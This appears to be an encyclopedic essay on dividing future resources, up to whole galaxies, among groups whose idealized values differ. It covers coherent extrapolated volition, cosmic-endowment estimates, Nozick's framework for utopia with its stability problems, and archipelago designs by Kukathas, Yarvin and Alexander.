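# Dividing resources among groups whose idealized values differ

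## What would be divided, and why division is proposed

A partition is an arrangement that gives each person or group resources to run by its own values, instead of setting one goal for everyone. Philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future have proposed partitions of very different sizes, from self-governing towns to whole galaxies. The best-known proposal for self-governing towns is Robert Nozick's framework for utopia, published in 1974. All of these proposals respond to the worry that people may go on disagreeing about what is good even after they have the facts and all the time they need to think. If so, no single goal for the world will suit everyone. A zone is the land, computing power or region of space that one person or group controls under a partition. Most proposals also need a framework authority, a common body or mechanism that protects the boundaries between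 zones, people's freedom to leave, and any rules that bind every zone.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give a simple case in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Most people in some future society hold fairly ordinary moral views, and the good society they want could fit inside the Milky Way. A smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, so each further galaxy of happy beings adds as much value as the last. If only the majority's goal is pursued, the other galaxies stay empty or fill up with things the utilitarians hardly value, and the utilitarians think almost all of what the future could have held is lost. If only the utilitarian goal is pursued, the Milky Way also goes to whatever arrangement of matter yields the most wellbeing,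 and the majority may lose its society altogether. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians take the rest, each side gets nearly everything it wants. Some 20 billion galaxies are in reach, so the utilitarians give up only about one part in 20 billion.

This case is easy because the two groups want such different amounts. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different deities, so no shared activity would serve both. If each wants unlimited worship of their own deity, and values each additional amount equally, an even split gives each half of what full control would bring. In expectation, that is worth exactly as much to each as a fair coin toss for the whole. The benefit of dividing resources therefore depends on how quickly the parties' wants are satisfied and on whether they can trade afterwards.

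### Idealized values and coherent extrapolated volition

Idealized values are what a person or group would value after ideal reflection, with better information, greater consistency, and time to think. They are considered instead of what people say they want today because some wishes rest on mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him.

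Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wanted a goal that could be given to an extremely powerful AI without letting its programmers impose their own morality on everyone else. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI works out what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would then act only to the extent that these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a likely example of agreement: nearly all humans, on reflection, would want the AI not to turn them into paperclips.

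People's extrapolated wishes will also conflict, and Yudkowsky wanted to weigh them by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Under his proposal, blocking an outcome takes less agreement than steering the world toward a specific one. Where nobody can predict which way humanity would go, the AI leaves the options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

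Yudkowsky began to doubt these rules before he finished the essay. He came to see CEV only as a starting procedure for asking humanity what should replace it, and he worried that a built-in requirement to compromise would make it almost impossible to adopt anything better. So he made the rules about agreement optional, and a strong enough majority might be able to rewrite the procedure outright.

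Yudkowsky admits that this leaves minorities exposed. He imagines a humanity in which 80% turn out selfish on reflection and 20% care about fairness. The 80% might adopt a rule that anyone who has computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them, or they might shut the 20% out of the process entirely. He calls this a real possibility. He still refuses to include a bill of rights, because he says he would get some of the rights wrong. The main safeguard he leaves is a person who can switch the process off before it takes effect. The computing-power rule in his example is a minimal partition, with private zones and no framework authority that can intervene. It is bad for the beings inside the zones, and it also offends everyone who has a "nosy" preference about what happens in someone else's zone.

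Yudkowsky accepts giving each individual a share as a possible end point, but not as the first step. A collective process can decide to hand power to individuals, but once individuals each have a domain, they have no way to go back and redesign the rules between them. Any early mistake about who counts as an individual would be permanent. He worries in particular about infants. Parents wish for their baby to grow into an adult human, but an AI that extrapolated the mind of a six-month-old in isolation might develop it into something quite different. This is a serious objection to any partition whose terms nobody can later change, though it is weaker where the framework authority can amend them.

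### Why reflection might leave disagreement

How much an AI following CEV could do depends on how far people's idealized values agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect them to agree much less than present appearances suggest. People with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but those goods help with almost any aim. A hedonist, who values only pleasure, and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure disease. Once disease is gone and technology can shape lives much more precisely, the hedonist may come to favor a uniform bliss with few preferences left, which the other person may consider a step backward. Some present agreement also reflects pressure to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation against plural marriage, and the church gave it up.

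People have also done very little reflecting so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot and go ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill think further reflection could drive people's values apart in the same way, especially if some people stay roughly as they are while others upload and rebuild their minds, each with differently trained AI advisers. The comparison depends on reflection being at least partly random. If good arguments lead people towards the same views, more reflection will bring them together, so the comparison illustrates the claim but gives little independent reason to believe it.

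Their main argument applies if moral antirealism is true, meaning that there are no moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. In that case, nothing outside a person determines the correct way for her to idealize her values. She has to use the procedure she prefers, and that procedure has what Forethought's essay calls free parameters. These include how to resolve contradictions among her preferences (if she cares about consistency at all), how much a strong intuition should count against a simple theory, and how far from her starting point she is willing to be led. Two people can make these choices differently and end up with different values, without either making an error of fact or logic.

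The moral theories they arrive at also leave questions open. If both become classical utilitarians, they must still agree on what pleasure consists of, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best out of a vast range that includes many nobody has yet had. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare relying on shared human preferences here to hoping that two people will pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

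They require very close agreement, though. They take as given an earlier essay in their series, which argued that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value. If that is right, two groups whose views nearly match can each still lose most of what they care about when the other's view prevails. Someone who rejects that premise could accept the whole argument about free parameters and still think that one broadly shared goal would do well enough for everybody.

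One argument for convergence is that many moral disputes are really about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalized euthanasia, and better information would end those disputes. Another is that if there are moral facts, or if having a good experience inclines one to judge it good, people could reach the same values through reflection, wherever they start. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that shared moral belief is more likely if moral facts exist, but they doubt that people would act on a true morality that struck them as alien.

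They do not treat lasting disagreement as certain. The common intermediate view, that humans would converge with each other but AIs and aliens would not, seems least plausible to them. They recommend acting mostly as if broad convergence were true, because they think the future would then hold more value and the best actions could do more good.

### How much there is to divide

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so nothing sent from Earth could ever reach sufficiently distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. That region contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe. These figures assume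 the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that a model without accelerating expansion would require a new analysis.

His 20 billion is an upper limit because it assumes travel at the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, instead considered self-replicating probes launched with energy from a swarm of solar collectors built out of the planet Mercury. They calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy within range. The range depends on launch speed, and they used speeds suited to probes that brake with fission, fusion or antimatter rockets. The last column below shows their galaxy counts and Ord's, each divided equally among the people now alive, taken as 8.3 billion.

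| Launch or travel speed | Galaxies in reach | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light (Ord) | 20 billion | about 2.4 galaxies each |
| 99% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 4.13 billion | one galaxy for every 2 people |
| 80% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 762 million | one galaxy for every 11 people |
| 50% of light speed (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 116 million | one galaxy for every 72 people |

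Speed explains only part of the gap between the two sources. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only "bright" galaxies and assumed coasting probes, which the expansion of space slows down. According to Ord, a craft that coasts may reach only half as far as one that maintains its speed. The amount of matter within reach varies with the cube of the distance, so a craft holding a steady tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter reachable at light speed.

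Galaxies also make a poor unit for an equal division because they differ so much in size. One person's share of Ord's total would contain between 120 billion and 12 trillion stars, compared with about 250 billion in the Milky Way. Ord estimates the starlight of the whole reachable region at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. One person's share of that is about an eighth of the Milky Way's output, which is less than one would expect from 2.4 galaxies but still some 4 × 10²³ times the power that humanity now controls.

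All these figures hold only if nobody else has settled the galaxies first, and even a very advanced civilization might be unable to tell in advance whether aliens had settled a distant one. There is plenty of time to negotiate how to divide the resources. Around three galaxies move out of reach each year, but that is one five-billionth of the total, and by Ord's figures a million-year delay would lose about 0.02% of them.

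### Territory, computing power and law

Proposals differ in what they would divide. Territory, whether a valley or a galaxy, has a location and neighbors, and equal amounts can differ greatly in value. Some groups might want rocky planets in a habitable zone, and others might value the region around the Sun more than anything farther away.

Computing power matters to anyone who expects people to live in simulated surroundings or machines to run minds. It is far easier to divide equally than land, but harder to monitor. The torture in Yudkowsky's example could happen inside a machine without any neighbor noticing.

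Legal authority over people does not require separate territory. Under personal law, two families on the same street can marry, divorce and inherit by the rules of different religions. The difficulty comes when people under different laws marry or have a dispute with each other, because someone must decide whose law applies.

A partition has to settle who gets a share and how large each share is, whichever of these it divides. It has to address the objections of outsiders who find the conduct inside another zone abhorrent. It must also let people leave and account for children who grow up in zones they did not choose. Finally, it has to last even when one zone becomes strong enough to take over the rest.

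The evidence on these questions is very uneven. Philosophical argument can show what a proposal commits its supporters to, and formal theory can prove which divisions would be stable or fair under stated assumptions, but neither can establish that real people would behave as assumed. Experiments can isolate causes, though usually with small stakes and over short periods. Migration data cover real moves, but people move because of jobs and rents as well as values. Records of communes and other communities founded on shared values show how long they last, though their founders were unusual people. Court cases about leaving a community show what happens when someone contests the exit, but reveal little about people who left quietly or never tried to leave. Histories of separate religious laws cover centuries, mostly under empires and states that kept final authority. Studies of civil war examine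 divisions that often came after the worst of the fighting, so it is hard to separate the effects of the border from those of the war.

Nobody has observed a cosmic division, so claims about one rest on reasoning about technology that does not yet exist. Armstrong and Sandberg call their version of this reasoning exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build. Researchers can use it to estimate how many galaxies a probe might reach, but not to determine whether the owners of those galaxies would leave one another alone. The only evidence so far about how owners treat one another comes from people sharing one planet.

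## Nozick's argument that utopia is a framework for many communities

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, came to the idea of a partition by asking what the best of all possible worlds would be. He spends most of the book defending the minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. In the last chapter he worries that such a state could never inspire anyone. He answers that it is the framework within which people can try out almost every kind of utopia, each in its own community. He means this as an argument for the minimal state that does not depend on the theory of individual rights in the rest of the book.

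### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world, including its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants all have the same power, so they may stay or leave for worlds they imagine, and the people in those worlds may do the same. Nozick calls a world an "association" if every rational inhabitant may leave it for any other such world she can imagine. If some may not, he calls it an "east-berlin", after the half of Berlin whose government then kept its citizens behind a wall.

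People would stop leaving and creating associations only if they reached stable ones. In a stable association, no member can imagine another association that she would rather live in and that she believes would last. Each member has the best association available to her by her own standards, which is what Nozick means by utopia. People with different standards would end up in different associations.

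Suppose you set up an association in which you are absolute monarch and live off everyone else. The others would be better off in the same world without you, so they would leave. The same reasoning applies if there are several exploiters. In general, a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off in an association of their own.

This condition is closely related to what economists call the core. An allocation of goods is in the core if no coalition of traders could make all its members better off using only what those members own. Similarly, a way of grouping people into communities and sharing the benefits within each one is in the core if no set of people has reason to leave. Economists had already proved that every equilibrium of a competitive market is in the core, and Nozick hoped for similar results about communities. He warned that the theorems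 did not carry over directly, because his model is more complicated than their markets. He also noticed that a dissatisfied group might stay because its members could not agree on how to divide what they would gain by leaving.

### What competition pays each member

Nozick then works out the terms on which an association would accept a new member. The existing members will admit her only if they gain at least as much from her presence as they give up to get her. If they would gain 30 units of benefit, they will give her up to 30. If they offer only 10, another association that values her equally can offer 15 and still gain. She can imagine as many rival associations as she likes, so the offers rise until she gets close to the full 30. Those 30 units are her marginal contribution, the difference her membership makes to the others. Nozick concludes that every member of a stable association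 receives her marginal contribution, though he calls the argument intuitive and gives no formal proof.

Nozick allows exceptions by consent. Members may make gifts, and if they all accept some other principle, such as equal shares, they will divide things that way. Everyone must agree because anyone who doesn't can leave for a world run on her own principle. He admits that a principle everyone in some world accepts might still be atrocious.

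The bidding also depends on what people want. If you could imagine slaves whose greatest wish was to live in exactly the world you had made for them, no rival world could attract them. Nozick therefore forbids you to imagine a world whose inhabitants must most want to live there, or must most want to obey some particular person. He also forbids giving them a history that you know will produce the same wish. This rule is easy to impose in a thought experiment, but real communities shape the wants of everyone who grows up in them, which is one reason Nozick found children a difficult case.

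### Why there may be no stable arrangement

Nozick does not prove that stable associations exist, and he describes a case in which there are none. Suppose a community of *n* members has total utility *n*² and divides it equally, so each member gets *n*. Everyone always gains by moving to a larger community, so no finite community is stable.

In the same example, the community cannot pay every member her marginal contribution. The tenth member raises the total from 81 to 100, so she contributes 19. The members are interchangeable, so each of the ten can claim 19, and their claims add up to 190 when the total is only 100. The same problem arises whenever each newcomer adds more than the one before. Nozick's conclusion about payment therefore holds only if the benefits of size eventually diminish.

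Nozick thought stability was more likely because a person can gain more from membership than the others give up by including her. Living among talented people of many kinds is a great benefit, and they may lose nothing by having her there. This gives people a reason to stay, but such benefits may also grow with a community's size, which would push people toward ever larger communities, as in the *n*² case.

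Stability can fail even when communities have no tendency to grow. Take three people, A, B and C, who each have a preferred partner: A prefers B to C, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B. Each would rather be in a pair with either of the others than in a group of three, and would rather be in a group of three than alone. There are five ways to divide them up, and in each one, two of them would both prefer to form a new pair.

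| Arrangement | Pair that breaks it | Why both members gain |
|---|---|---|
| All three alone | Any pair | Both prefer a pair to being alone |
| All three together | Any pair | Both prefer a pair to the group of three |
| A with B, C alone | B and C | B prefers C to A, and C no longer lives alone |
| B with C, A alone | A and C | C prefers A to B, and A no longer lives alone |
| A with C, B alone | A and B | A prefers B to C, and B no longer lives alone |

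The core is empty, and if people act on their preferences, they switch in an endless cycle: B leaves A for C, C leaves B for A, and A leaves C for B.

Game theorists call this a hedonic game, meaning that each person cares only about who else is in her group. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez in 2001, and Bogomolnaia and Jackson in 2002, looked for conditions under which such games have stable outcomes. One condition from the 2001 work, the top-coalition property, requires that any set of people contain a group whose members all like that group at least as much as any other they could form within the set. One can then build a stable division by finding such a group in the whole population, setting it aside, and repeating the process with the remaining people until everyone has a group. Members of the first group have no reason to leave. Members of the second could do better only by joining with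 someone from the first, who has no reason to leave, and the same holds for every later group. A, B and C do not meet the condition, because A's favorite group is AB, B's is BC and C's is AC.

A partition by idealized values might well meet this condition if people most want to live with others who share their values. But the partition might fail if artists most want to live among engineers, engineers among merchants, and merchants among artists. Nozick expected stable associations to contain people with varied talents who delight in one another, but such admiration need not be mutual.

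### Whether the definition of stability works

Nozick's definition of stability is also circular, because on his account people leave an association only for another stable one. The restriction is reasonable because someone who would love to be an absolute monarch can always imagine a world she would prefer, but her subjects would leave it, so that world should not count against the one she lives in. Nozick nevertheless wrote that the circular explanation "won't do", and he found no replacement that gave interesting results.

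In the earlier example of A, B and C, the pair AB is stable only if BC is not, because B would rather be in BC. Similarly, BC is stable only if AC is not, and AC is stable only if AB is not. If AB is stable, then BC is unstable, which makes AC stable, which makes AB unstable. If AB is unstable, the same steps make it stable, so both assumptions lead to a contradiction.

In other cases the definition allows too many answers. Suppose Ann and Ben have only three worlds to choose from, with strict, moderate and lax rules, and each world needs both of them. Ann likes strict rules best and lax rules least, and Ben's order is the reverse. We can call the moderate world stable and the others unstable, since Ben would leave the strict world for the moderate one and Ann would leave the lax world for it. But we can also call the strict world stable and the other two unstable, since Ann would leave either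 of them for it. Both sets of labels fit the definition. Under the first set, the moderate world is a utopia even though it is neither Ann's favorite nor Ben's.

The political philosopher Ralf Bader defends the circular definition in *The framework for utopia*. He expands it into a series of conditions: a world is stable if nobody in it can imagine a better one, or if every better one is unstable because somebody there can imagine a stable world that is better still, and so on. He accepts that the series may never end. He also assumes that there is an upper limit to how good a world can be, which he finds plausible because he compares worlds only by their institutions. That assumption rules out the *n*² case, but A, B and C still produce a contradiction even though each has a favorite pair.

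One could instead drop the second requirement of stability. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, presents Nozick's argument this way, calling a world stable if its members judge it the best possible. This definition is not circular, and it never counts a world as utopia when a member would prefer another. Its disadvantage is that hardly any world will qualify, because one member who would rather be monarch is enough to disqualify it.

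Nozick could also point to his original wording, in which members compare their world with others that they *believe* would last. B either believes that BC would last or does not, so the contradiction disappears. But stability then depends on how accurate people's beliefs are. People might stay in a miserable world because they wrongly think that every better one would collapse, and Bader counts such mistakes among the ways a stable association can fail to be a utopia.

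### From imagined worlds to real communities

Nozick's framework replaces the model's imagined worlds with a wide range of communities that people may join if the members accept them, leave if they wish, and shape as they like. He lists four ways the framework differs from the model. People cannot create the neighbors they would like to have, so too few people may want the community someone has in mind. Real communities interfere with one another and need some way to settle disputes. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes money and effort. Some communities may also try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

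Nozick accepts that when we cannot meet every condition of an ideal, meeting as many as possible is not always the best policy, and something quite different may be better. He therefore gives reasons for the framework that do not rely on the model. People differ in temperament, talents and values, and even those who share values weigh them differently. He names about three dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and asks whether any one society would be best for them all. More people can come close to the life they want if they can choose among many kinds of community than if there is only one kind.

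He also has an argument for readers who think one kind of society is best for everyone. Human relationships are too complex for anyone to work out the details of that society in advance, so it is better to let people try many communities and abandon or change the ones they dislike. Later founders can then learn from those that survive. Nozick calls this a filter device, as opposed to a design device, in which people plan the best society. The argument still applies if everyone's idealized values agree, since people would have to discover what those values require in practice. Bader objects that the argument does not single out a minimal state. People who are reluctant to experiment might find good communities faster if a government paid them to do so. Nozick recognized this possibility but wanted people to be free to stagnate.

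### Three kinds of utopian

Nozick expects people with very different visions of utopia to support the framework, and he divides utopians by how they want their vision to spread. Existential utopians want a certain kind of community to exist so that those who like it can live there, and they can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionary utopians want everyone to live in one kind of community but insist that people join by choice. They don't especially value variety, but they can accept the framework because it lets them keep persuading others. Imperialistic utopians are willing to force everyone into one pattern, and they will oppose the framework as long as anybody disagrees with them.

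An imperialist can argue consistently for imposing her pattern on others. If she thinks that it is best even for corrupt people, that they will never choose it, and that nothing will make them better, it follows that somebody must impose it forever. Nozick replies that the people who hold this view are plainly fallible, so few others will trust them with dictatorial power. He also thinks that freedom helps people develop the judgment they need to use it. This is a practical reply, and it would have less force against an imperialist who could show that she knew everyone's idealized values.

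According to Bader, critics who say that the framework bans imperialist communities have misread it. Imperialists may found a community and run it entirely on their own principles, but they may not conquer their neighbors. This leaves their nosy preferences, which are preferences about how other people live, unsatisfied. Bader defends excluding such preferences on the grounds that utopia is supposed to be best for each person, so it can include only preferences that could all be satisfied together whatever people happened to want. Preferences about one's own community pass this test, while preferences about other people's communities often conflict. The test explains why no partition can guarantee that nosy preferences will be satisfied. But it would not persuade someone whose deepest values concern how others live, because that person has no reason to accept a definition of utopia that excludes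 those values.

### What a community may do that a nation may not

The framework is libertarian, but Nozick does not expect the communities inside it to be. A community may censor books, restrict sexual behavior or require its members to share everything equally. A kibbutz, an Israeli communal settlement, may redistribute income among its members and refuse to let them opt out while they remain members. Yet Nozick denies that a nation may do the same to its citizens, so he has to explain the difference.

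Nozick thinks the difference between a small community and a nation is that members of a small community meet face to face. They cannot avoid nonconformists, whose conduct therefore affects how they live, whereas citizens of a nation may be unhappy that nonconformists exist without ever having to deal with them. Members of a small community can also own its land jointly and set rules for its use, while citizens do not jointly own their country. Nozick rejects the idea that the difference lies in how many alternatives people have. Even if almost everyone chose communism and no other kind of community could survive, a communist community would not have to exempt a reluctant resident, because she has no right to other people's help in making her way of life possible.

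The explanation works best for a commune on its own land. Nozick considers a village where people own their houses separately but share the streets. He asks whether a majority that may ban nudity there because they find it offensive may also require everyone to wear a badge proving that they have given to the poor. He could not see an answer. Many of the zones in proposals for dividing galaxies would also be far too large for their members to know each other. By Nozick's reasoning, they would be more like nations, so their governments could not claim the freedom he gives a kibbutz.

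People may also join a community they like and then see it change. Nozick admits that telling someone to leave is much harsher than telling her not to join, since she may have made friends there and spent much of her life there. His solution is a contract she can insist on before joining, which requires the community to compensate dissenters if it departs from an agreed structure. She can use the money to move. This helps people who can foresee the danger and are in a position to bargain.

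Nozick's framework authority is a central body that stops communities from invading one another, settles disputes and enforces the right to leave. He does not say how people should choose or control it. He also leaves open what someone may take with her when she leaves, and what happens if the community paid for her education on the understanding that she would stay, or wants to punish her for an offense.

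### Why people might stay in a place they do not prefer

In the model, people who stay in a world show that they cannot think of a better one that would last. Bader points out that this inference fails in real life. Someone may prefer another community but stay because the burden of moving would outweigh the benefit, or because somebody forces her to. Stability is therefore a sign of utopia only where people are free to leave and moving imposes no burden. A community may keep its members for generations because it is a good place to live or because leaving is hard. Any test of whether people move to match their values has to distinguish these explanations, including tests of the economist Charles Tiebout's model of how people choose local governments.

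Nozick could reply that he listed moving costs himself and claimed only that the framework comes closer to the ideal than the alternatives. Bader answers that the minimal state may not come closest. If moving costs keep people in places they dislike, a larger state that reduced those costs could bring more of them nearer to utopia. Helping the majority could even require force. Suppose a community that many people love would fail without one member, who would rather live elsewhere. Making him stay would leave him worse off but many others better off. Nozick would refuse because this would violate the man's rights, but he would then be relying on the theory of rights that this argument was supposed to do without.

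Bader finds the same difficulty elsewhere. If all that matters is that everyone now alive prefers her own community to any other, a ruler could achieve this by brainwashing or killing the discontented. Nozick's theory of rights forbids both, but the model by itself does not. His theory of rights also allows a community to hold a member to a promise to stay, whereas the utopian argument implies that she should be able to leave if she changes her mind, because keeping her there leaves her in a community she no longer thinks best.

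### Whether the framework is neutral, and whether it needs a state

Fowler (1980), in *Stability and Utopia*, objects that, from the communities' point of view, the minimal state forces its own ideals on them. Bader agrees that people in Nozick's framework can choose their community but not the framework itself. He replies that any other framework would have the same fault, and that this one at least has ideals compatible with whatever people want for their own communities. Nozick himself answers that the framework should be permanently voluntary and is rigid only at a very general level. He still held a similar view in 2001, when he wrote that a society should coercively demand only "the ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*). Even if these replies show that the framework imposes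 little, it still conflicts with the values of a group that believes it must stop cruelty everywhere.

In *E pluribus plurum* (2012), Chandran Kukathas denies that Nozick's framework is a minimal state. Kukathas, who has proposed a loose archipelago of communities himself, thinks Nozick was wrong to reject anarchy. A state needs taxes, which might destroy communities that produce little surplus. A state that guarantees that people can leave their communities must also decide how easy to make leaving, and its decisions may obstruct the growth of the communities it is meant to protect. In Kukathas's view, a state always has its own interests and way of life, and the power to reshape society to suit them.

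Mark Friedman defends Nozick in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a post on his blog, Natural Rights Libertarian. Nozick tried to show that people who respected each other's rights would move from anarchy to a minimal state through voluntary steps, beginning with contracts for protection. If they would, Friedman says, anarchists have no moral basis for rejecting that state. He also argues that the misconduct of actual states does not refute Nozick, who was describing an ideal one. He adds that where anarchy exists today, it is violent and chaotic.

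Friedman's reply may show that a minimal state would be legitimate, but Kukathas's complaint is that it would protect utopias poorly. Appealing to the voluntary steps also relies on the theory of rights again, as in the case of the man whom the community needs. Bader's analysis leaves room for Kukathas's complaint, because Bader thinks Nozick shows at most that no state larger than the minimal one is compatible with every utopia, and that something smaller, or no state at all, might do as well.

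Bader also argues that the central authority must know who owns what to stop communities from seizing one another's assets, but the utopian argument provides no theory of ownership. This hardly matters in the model, because anyone who wants more room can imagine another world. Real communities need land, and the people who arrive first may take the best of it.

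## Proposed designs, from island archipelagos to private universes and divided galaxies

Later writers have filled in some of the practical details that Nozick left open. Their designs differ in who gets a zone, what the framework authority does, what it forbids in every zone, and how people leave.

### Kukathas's archipelago

Kukathas gives the framework authority very little to do. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he starts from the claim that people have a basic interest in living by their conscience, so they should be free to associate with anyone willing, on whatever terms they accept. Any group may form a community, and its authority lasts as long as its members go along with it. This protects many communities that liberals dislike, such as those that give women a lower status. Kukathas pictures society as an archipelago of separate and overlapping authorities in a sea of mutual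 toleration, with no higher authority entitled to make each island just.

No community may keep people as members against their will. But Kukathas counts a woman as free to leave even if she would lose her family and her livelihood, because he thinks those losses affect her decision and not her freedom to make it. A common authority may keep the peace between communities, but it should not reform them to make leaving easier. This keeps the framework close to neutral, though a member with no money and nowhere to go gains little from a right that only prevents others from holding her by force. Consent is also hard to judge, most of all in people who grew up in the community. Survey & Range's *The Archipelago* (2026), a short blog post on designs of this kind, points out that persuasion and desire complicate consent.

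### Yarvin's city-states run as firms

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger, relied on the profit motive instead of toleration. In *Patchwork* (2008), which he published under the name Mencius Moldbug, he proposed replacing today's countries with many small sovereign states, each owned by shareholders. Residents would be customers without a vote, and those who disliked their government would move to another.

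In his Astral Codex Ten essay *Moldbug Sold Out*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how Yarvin meant to keep rulers in check. Yarvin thought that anyone who has to win power, whether by election or by coup, must then reward the people who helped. The ruler in his design therefore answers to no voters, but a board of directors can remove him at any time. The state's shareholders want it to stay small and efficient because waste reduces their profits. Every weapon, down to small arms, needs an authorization code to fire, so rebels' weapons would not work. People and money could move between the city-states with few barriers.

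No authority stands above the city-states, and international law does not bind them, so residents can rely only on the ruler's interest in keeping them as customers. A post on Econlib (2009), an economics website, discussed a similar proposal and quoted the economist Peter Leeson's objection that a proprietor with a monopoly would make the most money by extorting his tenants and breaking his contracts with them. The post's author replied that a Hilton hotel also has some power over its guests, but not much, because they can check out.

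The comparison fails because a Hilton that locked its guests in would have to answer to the police, but Yarvin's ruler controls every working weapon in the city. If the city stopped attracting newcomers, its owners might earn more by preventing existing residents from leaving with their savings. The Substack writer vincentl3 recalls that early readers of Yarvin's blog, including the libertarian Nick Szabo, similarly argued that the rulers of a sovereign state have quite different incentives from the managers of a company. Alexander was also "far from convinced" in an essay released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), where he called the internet the closest thing we are likely to get to small corporate states competing for migrants.

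### Alexander's archipelago and its central government

Alexander's own design gives people a much stronger guarantee that they can leave. He presented it in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) as a way around a problem with the principle that people may do anything that does not harm others. If only violence and theft count as harm, a society can do nothing about tobacco advertising, which gets more people to smoke. If indirect harm counts too, almost any group can find grounds to ban what it dislikes. Opponents of gay marriage can claim that it spreads disease, and opponents of religious schools can claim that pupils at these schools grow up to commit hate crimes. Alexander wanted to let people live under strict social rules without forcing those rules on everyone else.

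He imagines a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a self-sustaining colony. Each colony writes a charter and invites only people who agree with it. One may be an absolute monarchy and another a direct democracy. Conservatives can ban films they consider unwholesome, and dieters can ban open boxes of donuts at work.

A central government called UniGov has authority over all the colonies, which pay for its army. The army stops any colony that invades another. UniGov also deals with harmful spillovers, and can use force to stop carbon emissions from some islands if they threaten the rest. Each colony decides how much outside information to let in, and nobody may broadcast into a colony that does not want it. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy. The capital admits everyone, and a person with enough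 supporters can get a ship and start a new colony. UniGov threatens to destroy any city that forces people to stay. It also regulates child-rearing and makes sure every child learns about the other colonies.

Free movement would let parents move to a colony with high taxes and good schools, then leave when their children finished school to avoid paying for other people's children. Alexander suggests that UniGov might charge such people extra tax. It might keep the money rather than send it to the colony they left, since a lesbian who had fled a Christian colony should not have to support the people who oppressed her. When he discusses racial segregation, he also proposes taxes that move money from richer communities to poorer ones.

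Alexander says UniGov does very little beyond its work on children and taxes, but it also has to decide which spillovers count as harm, which reopens the argument the archipelago was supposed to avoid. If a colony's schools teach children to hate gay people, and some of those children later move to the capital, UniGov must decide whether the schools have harmed the capital. Alexander does not say who chooses UniGov's leaders or what would stop them from misusing the army. He expects residents to be proud of UniGov, but people who pay its taxes without any say in its decisions might not be. Free exit could also undermine the strict rules that some colonies exist to enforce, because a member facing punishment could ask for a ticket out.

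He doubted that the design would work on Earth, which has no empty frontier. Americans can already choose among fifty states with different laws, but he saw few moving for political reasons, because their jobs, friends and families keep them where they are. He still favored small steps toward an archipelago. He thought, for example, that a Canadian province should accredit a conservative Christian law school, since students who disliked its rules could go elsewhere. He also hoped that online communities would let people live by shared norms without moving. Meaningness, a philosophy website, identifies universalism, the belief that meanings must be the same for everyone everywhere, as the main ideological obstacle to such steps. Universalists see a neighbor's different way of life as a mistake that needs correcting.

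### Why so few people live this way already

Alexander returned to the subject in 2025 with *Should Strong Gods Bet On GDP?*. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had argued that a liberal society can be a platform on which people build close communities, without having to be one itself. Alexander liked the theory but guessed that fewer than 10% of Americans belong to a community with strong shared values, even counting groups as loose as the LGBTQ community. His best explanation was financial, since most people have to live near a job and building a town is expensive. If a technological singularity freed people from having to work, he expected more of them could join the Amish or found their own communities.

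Several readers disagreed with Alexander, who published their comments on Astral Codex Ten. One pointed out that the United States is already the richest nation in history and has some of the weakest communities. Another argued that most people want the benefits of a close community without its demands, and that the Amish and Hasidic Jews hold together by making it very hard to leave. Alexander replied that barriers to exit work best when people are poor. He argued that a community of similar people can hold together because its members would be less happy elsewhere, and that this works best when they can afford to choose where to live. He did not mind if such communities lasted only a generation or two, as long as new ones replaced them.

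Neither side had much more than anecdotes, and the 10% figure is a guess, but the disagreement matters for the archipelago. If people stay out of communities they would like because they lack money, greater wealth would fill the islands. If close communities hold together because leaving is hard, UniGov's free tickets would break many of them up.

### A federation that contains expansionist cultures

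Ramsahoye (2026) argues in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* that advanced AI could upset an archipelago in two opposite ways. If borders are open, a culture with AI-designed propaganda could spread until it replaced all the others. If communities close their borders and filter information to prevent this, each may become a place that nobody can leave. A state might even use AI to produce people who never want to leave, like the slaves in Nozick's thought experiment. Ramsahoye therefore wants cultures to be good at preserving themselves while people and ideas still move freely between them.

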